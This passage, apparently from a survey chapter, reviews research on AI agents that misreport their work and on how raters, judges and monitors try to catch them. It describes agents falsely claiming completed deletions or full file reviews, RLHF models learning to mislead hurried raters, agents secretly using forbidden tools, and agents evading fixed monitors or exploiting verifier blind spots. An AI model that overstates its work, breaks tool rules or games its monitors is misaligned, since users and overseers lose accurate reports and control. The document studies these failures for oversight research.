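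Reliable answers are hard to get. Lang and colleagues compare this to *eliciting latent knowledge*, a problem that Christiano and others described in 2021. A network trained to predict what will happen may represent facts that its users cannot observe, and the problem is how to extract them. Lang and colleagues called this unsolved in 2024. A solution would have to identify what the network represents about the computer and translate it into terms that people understand. The belief models of Lang and Forré need a similar translation, because they also rely on matching a network's features to human ones.

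Training the assistant to answer well can bring the original problem back. If raters reward the answers they find convincing and can check them only against the log, a false answer that agrees with the log gets the same reward as a true one. For example, when the log hides a failure, the false claim "I stopped after installing the drivers" still matches it. A trainer could reward accuracy on questions whose answers someone has verified, but verifying them takes as much effort as any other informed judgment, and an assistant trained on those questions might not answer the others as truthfully.

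## Language-model agents judged by their final answers

A language-model agent can search the web, run programs and edit files, and it usually ends its work by describing what it did. In a Gmail cleanup task in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The record of its tool calls showed the failure, but a user who saw only the reply would have had to check the mailbox to find out.

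Information about a failure is *withheld* if it never reaches the rater, like the error message that the software installer suppressed. It is *unchecked* if the rater receives it but doesn't use it, perhaps because the failed call is on line 900 of a log and the rater has three minutes. Giving the rater the full log supplies the withheld information, but it also adds material that a hurried rater may not check.

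Scoring by the final answer can reward false reports even without a human rater. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that common tests of tool-using agents give an invented result and an honest report of a failed tool the same score whenever both answers are wrong. But an invented result is occasionally right. If it is right 10% of the time and a correct answer scores 1, inventing results scores 0.1 on average and reporting the failure scores 0.

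### What a judge receives and what it is told to check

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used an automated judge to distinguish withheld information from information that was available but not checked. A scripted agent handled refund requests at a simulated support desk, and software inserted a single fault into copies of its correct runs. Four of the six fault types left the agent's reply unchanged. One of these was issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible.

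The judge was a language model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In one version of the test, it received only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault. That looks like partial success, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often, because the text in front of it was identical. Mohammadi therefore subtracted the share of correct runs that the judge flagged from the share of faulty ones. A score of 0 means that the judge cannot tell them apart, and 1 means that it always can. For faults that left the reply unchanged, the scores were:

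| What the judge received | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | About 0 | About 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

No instruction helped when the steps were missing. When the steps were available, the instruction made a difference of 0.31, which measures how much information the judge had received but not checked.

Telling the judge to check the steps did not make it check the reply. In another type of fault, the agent followed the procedure correctly but added an invented claim to its reply, such as that it had also cancelled a subscription. The judge had enough information to tell that no such step had occurred. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs. These results come from one small model and one simulated desk, so the rates may not carry over to stronger judges.

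*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a research agent found an essay's correct title but falsely reported that it had independently verified every condition in the question. Many of the judge settings found no error, apparently because the answer was right.

### Three minutes for a long story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had time-pressured human raters judge the output of two small language models, one for answering questions and one for programming, before and after RLHF.

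In the question task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story or article and argued for its choice. The 35 raters were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own tests.

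The team trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one learned from general chat preferences and the other from people's evaluations of arguments about such passages. For programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Change after RLHF | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
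|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that raters approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The outputs' true accuracy hardly changed. The false-positive rate in the last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its rise doesn't come from a change in which problems the model failed.

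These raters had access to the information they needed, so the experiment mainly tests limited checking. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A rater could read about a fifth of a passage in the time allowed. In the programming task, a rater could run any test but had to know which one would expose the error. One rater was certain a program was correct because it passed all four tests the rater wrote, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so lower effort doesn't explain the increase in errors.

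The reward models for the question task also had limited access. They received the question, the options and the model's argument, but not the passage. Like the feeding robot's reward model, they lacked the information needed to judge whether the behavior was good, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) argues that major bugs of this kind may explain much of the result. The training code also cut the stories so short that the model usually had no way to find the correct answer. When the critics repeated one of the question experiments with full stories and a newer model that could process them, accuracy rose with the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment. The original team replied that they had left out the passage deliberately, because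 real raters have no time to check long articles.

The human measurements still show that people became worse at judging these particular models. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a well-built reward model would receive the passage. Wen and colleagues' control supports this caution, since accuracy improved and the false-positive rate rose much less when they trained on true correctness instead.

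*Machine Bullshit* also compared a model before and after RLHF and found that both approval and misleading language increased. After training, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, and all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked became more frequent in a test with a shopping assistant.

### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

Newer agents leave a record of their tool calls, so software can compare the agents' reports with what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve recent models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. The team left all tools working and made sure that the files fit within each model's input limit. Some other tests deliberately create obstacles, such as those in *Are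 Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), which includes tasks where the researchers disabled every tool for reading the file in question.

They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. A language model then compared the agent's final reply and saved report with the list of opened files. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome:

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap unmentioned | Claimed a complete review |
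|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

In the last two columns, which together cover 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the reply misleads the user about how much the agent reviewed. Grok-4.6 made few false claims but usually kept silent about the gap. Claude Opus 5 never kept silent, but it falsely claimed a complete review in more than a third of its runs. Counting only false statements would make Grok-4.6 look much more reliable than it was.

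Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Requiring the agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents increased the number of files opened, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

These tests measure finished models, so they don't show whether human approval taught the models to report this way. An agent may also lack the same information as the evaluator. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it examined overstated success. In one case, a rebuilt plugin passed a test in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real client program, but hung when the user tried it. The agent had no record of that failure and had concluded too much from a narrow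 test.

Users notice some of these errors later. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies problems that users reported, and 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misstating what it had done. This figure doesn't measure how often the problem occurs per task, because people rarely write about an agent that worked and can't report errors they never found.

People can miss an agent's errors even when they have a record of its actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied twelve employees of a technology company as they supervised a web-browsing agent. The screen showed each action with a written description, next to a live view of the browser. One participant who was ordering food believed a log entry stating that three items were in the cart, although the browser showed two. Ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings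 from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong result.

The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In another twelve-person study, people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The estimates are rough with so few participants, but a clearer display evidently doesn't necessarily improve people's judgments.

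### A monitor, a verifier and a penalty

If people cannot read every record, another model might. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* turns this into a game between an agent and a monitor, and so avoids having to model what raters believe. The agent carries out a task, and an evaluator rewards it for the visible outcome. The monitor reads the full record and either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that it found none. A third model, the verifier, checks the monitor's statement and gives it a score V:

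| Monitor's statement | Score V |
|---|---|
| Correctly exposes a deception that the record proves | +c |
| Correctly reports no deception | 0 |
| Anything else, including false accusations and missed deceptions | −c |

The monitor's payoff is V. The agent's payoff is

$$R_{\text{obs}} - \lambda V$$

where R_obs is the evaluator's reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Taken literally, the formula would pay the agent a bonus whenever the monitor made a mistake, so in practice the software treats negative scores as zero when it computes the agent's penalty.

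In the solution that the researchers look for, the monitor makes the best possible statement about every record the agent could produce, and the agent chooses its policy with that in mind. They prove that such a solution always exists when the game is finite. To guarantee that the agent is honest in it, the penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by misleading the evaluator. Let D(π) be a policy's apparent value minus its true value, and let π\* be a best policy that is also honest. With a perfect verifier, the condition for every deceptive policy π is

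$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max V\big] > D(\pi) - D(\pi^*)$$

The expectation on the left is the average score of the monitor's best statement about that policy's records.

In the earlier software installer example, when CUDA installs successfully half the time, D is 1.5 for hiding errors and 0 for logging them. Half the hiding policy's attempts contain a hidden failure, so with c = 1 its average penalty is 0.5λ, and the condition requires λ to be above 3. But any λ above 2 would make hiding less attractive than logging, because their apparent values differ by only 1. The condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores the true value lost by hiding errors.

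The guarantee covers honesty but not the quality of the work. The assistant that attempts a CUDA installation that will probably fail, just to satisfy a suspicious rater, deceives nobody. The monitor would therefore detect no deception, and the penalty would leave the wasteful behavior unchanged.

A real verifier makes mistakes. Let ε be the largest amount by which its average score for any statement about any record differs from the correct score. The guarantee then also requires

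$$\varepsilon < \frac{c}{2}$$

along with a stricter penalty condition that allows for the error. The reason is that a correct statement should always score at least c more than an incorrect one. Suppose c = 1 and the agent was honest, so that "no deception" deserves 0 and a false accusation deserves −1. If the verifier can be off by 0.4 in either direction, the scores might be −0.4 and −0.6, and the monitor still does better by telling the truth. If it can be off by 0.6, they might be −0.6 and −0.4, and training would teach the monitor to accuse honest agents.

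To keep these errors small, the monitor has to quote the suspicious behavior and up to four pieces of evidence word for word. Software rejects any quotation that doesn't appear in the record. The verifier then judges only whether the evidence supports the accusation. Training alternates between the monitor and the agent, with several monitor updates for each agent update, so that the monitor can keep up with new kinds of deception.

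### The gains are percentage points

The researchers tested the method on three small models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in three settings:

- In role-playing, the agent has a private work log of past misconduct, such as deliberately leaving security holes in a customer's website, and the customer asks what went wrong.
- In SearchQA, it answers factual questions by web search, but it can also use a lookup tool that returns the correct answer and that its instructions forbid.
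- In WebShop, it buys products that match a request, with two forbidden tools that make this easier.

The table below compares the game with the best alternative for each model. The alternatives include monitors that stay fixed during training and, in one cell, the original model without further training.

| Agent | Role-playing: deception rate | SearchQA: success without the forbidden tool | WebShop: success without forbidden tools |
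|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.3% against 60.4% | 38.2% against 21.3% | 67.2% against 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.4% against 22.4% | 46.8% against 27.6% | 79.7% against 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2% against 18.1% | 47.4% against 37.6% | 85.9% against 80.5% |
| Average difference | 26.0 points | 15.3 points | 39.8 points |

The paper reports these average gains as 26.0%, 15.3% and 39.8%, but they are differences in percentage points. The relative gain in WebShop is about 105%. The gains also vary widely between models. In WebShop, the game improved on the best alternative by 64.1 points for Qwen3-4B but by only 5.4 for Qwen3-8B, where the reported uncertainty is 7 to 8 points for each method.

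Training on the outcome alone had very different effects in the three settings. In SearchQA, the evaluator checked only whether the answer was correct, so it received no information about the forbidden tool. After ordinary reinforcement learning, all three agents used that tool in nearly every episode, as one would expect when the evaluator lacks this information. Whether this counts as deception depends partly on the definition, because agents had to state their sources and concealed the forbidden lookup in only 5% to 15% of episodes. In most of the others, they broke the rule openly.

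In role-playing, the reward model received everything, including the private log and the agent's reasoning, so any failure came from information it had but did not check. One agent, trained with a mixture of task and safety feedback, admitted to leaving security holes but wrote that it had done so "inadvertently", although the log recorded them as intentional. Reward training did not always increase deception in this setting. For Qwen3-8B, the deception rate fell from 69.0% to 30.9%, perhaps because the reward model could recognize some of the false explanations.

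Fixed monitors often worked at first and then failed. With one, deception declined early in training, then rose sharply as the agent found wording the monitor missed. Updating the monitor prevented this in all three settings.

### What a better monitor could still miss

The results come from agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and the deceptions were fairly simple to prove. For example, a call to a forbidden tool appears by name in the record. When a 3-billion-parameter monitor supervised Qwen3-8B, deception stayed as low as with the larger monitor. This is encouraging for using weaker models to supervise stronger agents, but the verifier in that test was still Qwen3-8B, the same model as the agent.

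Using a language model as the verifier recreates part of the original problem, because the monitor is rewarded for convincing the verifier and could learn to write accusations that only look well supported. The string check on exact quotations limits this. Without it, the verifier approved 50.6% of invalid accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool in almost every SearchQA episode. When the verifier gave its score without reasoning first, it rejected 87.1% of valid accusations, and the agent again used the forbidden tool in almost every episode.

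*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* reports an average verifier error of 0.176c for Qwen3-8B with all safeguards in place. This is well below the theorem's limit of 0.5c, but that limit applies to the worst-case error. The average is 2c times the 8.8% rate at which the verifier rejected valid accusations, because mistaking +c for −c is an error of 2c. If those rejections all involved one kind of deception that the verifier never recognizes, the error for that kind would be 2c, and an agent could learn to use it without penalty.

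Even a perfect verifier can check only what the record contains. In the mathematics, the monitor receives every state and action, but real records contain only what the software saved. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) notes that a judge working from the record alone cannot verify a database change that the record doesn't show. The records in *AgentHorizon* (2026) contain screenshots and lists of actions but not the full state of the applications. Its automated judges were also worst at identifying harmful side effects, so they missed some of what the records did contain.

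The installer would be a hard case for the game. A record of its commands would include the instruction to discard error messages, but not the discarded message. The monitor could quote the command and object to it, but could not prove that the installation had failed. Omissions are difficult for a similar reason, because four short quotations can't show that an agent never opened a file. Showing that requires checking all its tool calls, as Smyth and colleagues' software did.

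Inspecting the computer or database at the end would catch some of what the record leaves out. At Mohammadi's support desk, it would find every refund of the wrong amount, but it would miss an agent that refunded the right amount without checking the customer's eligibility, because the account balance would be the same either way.
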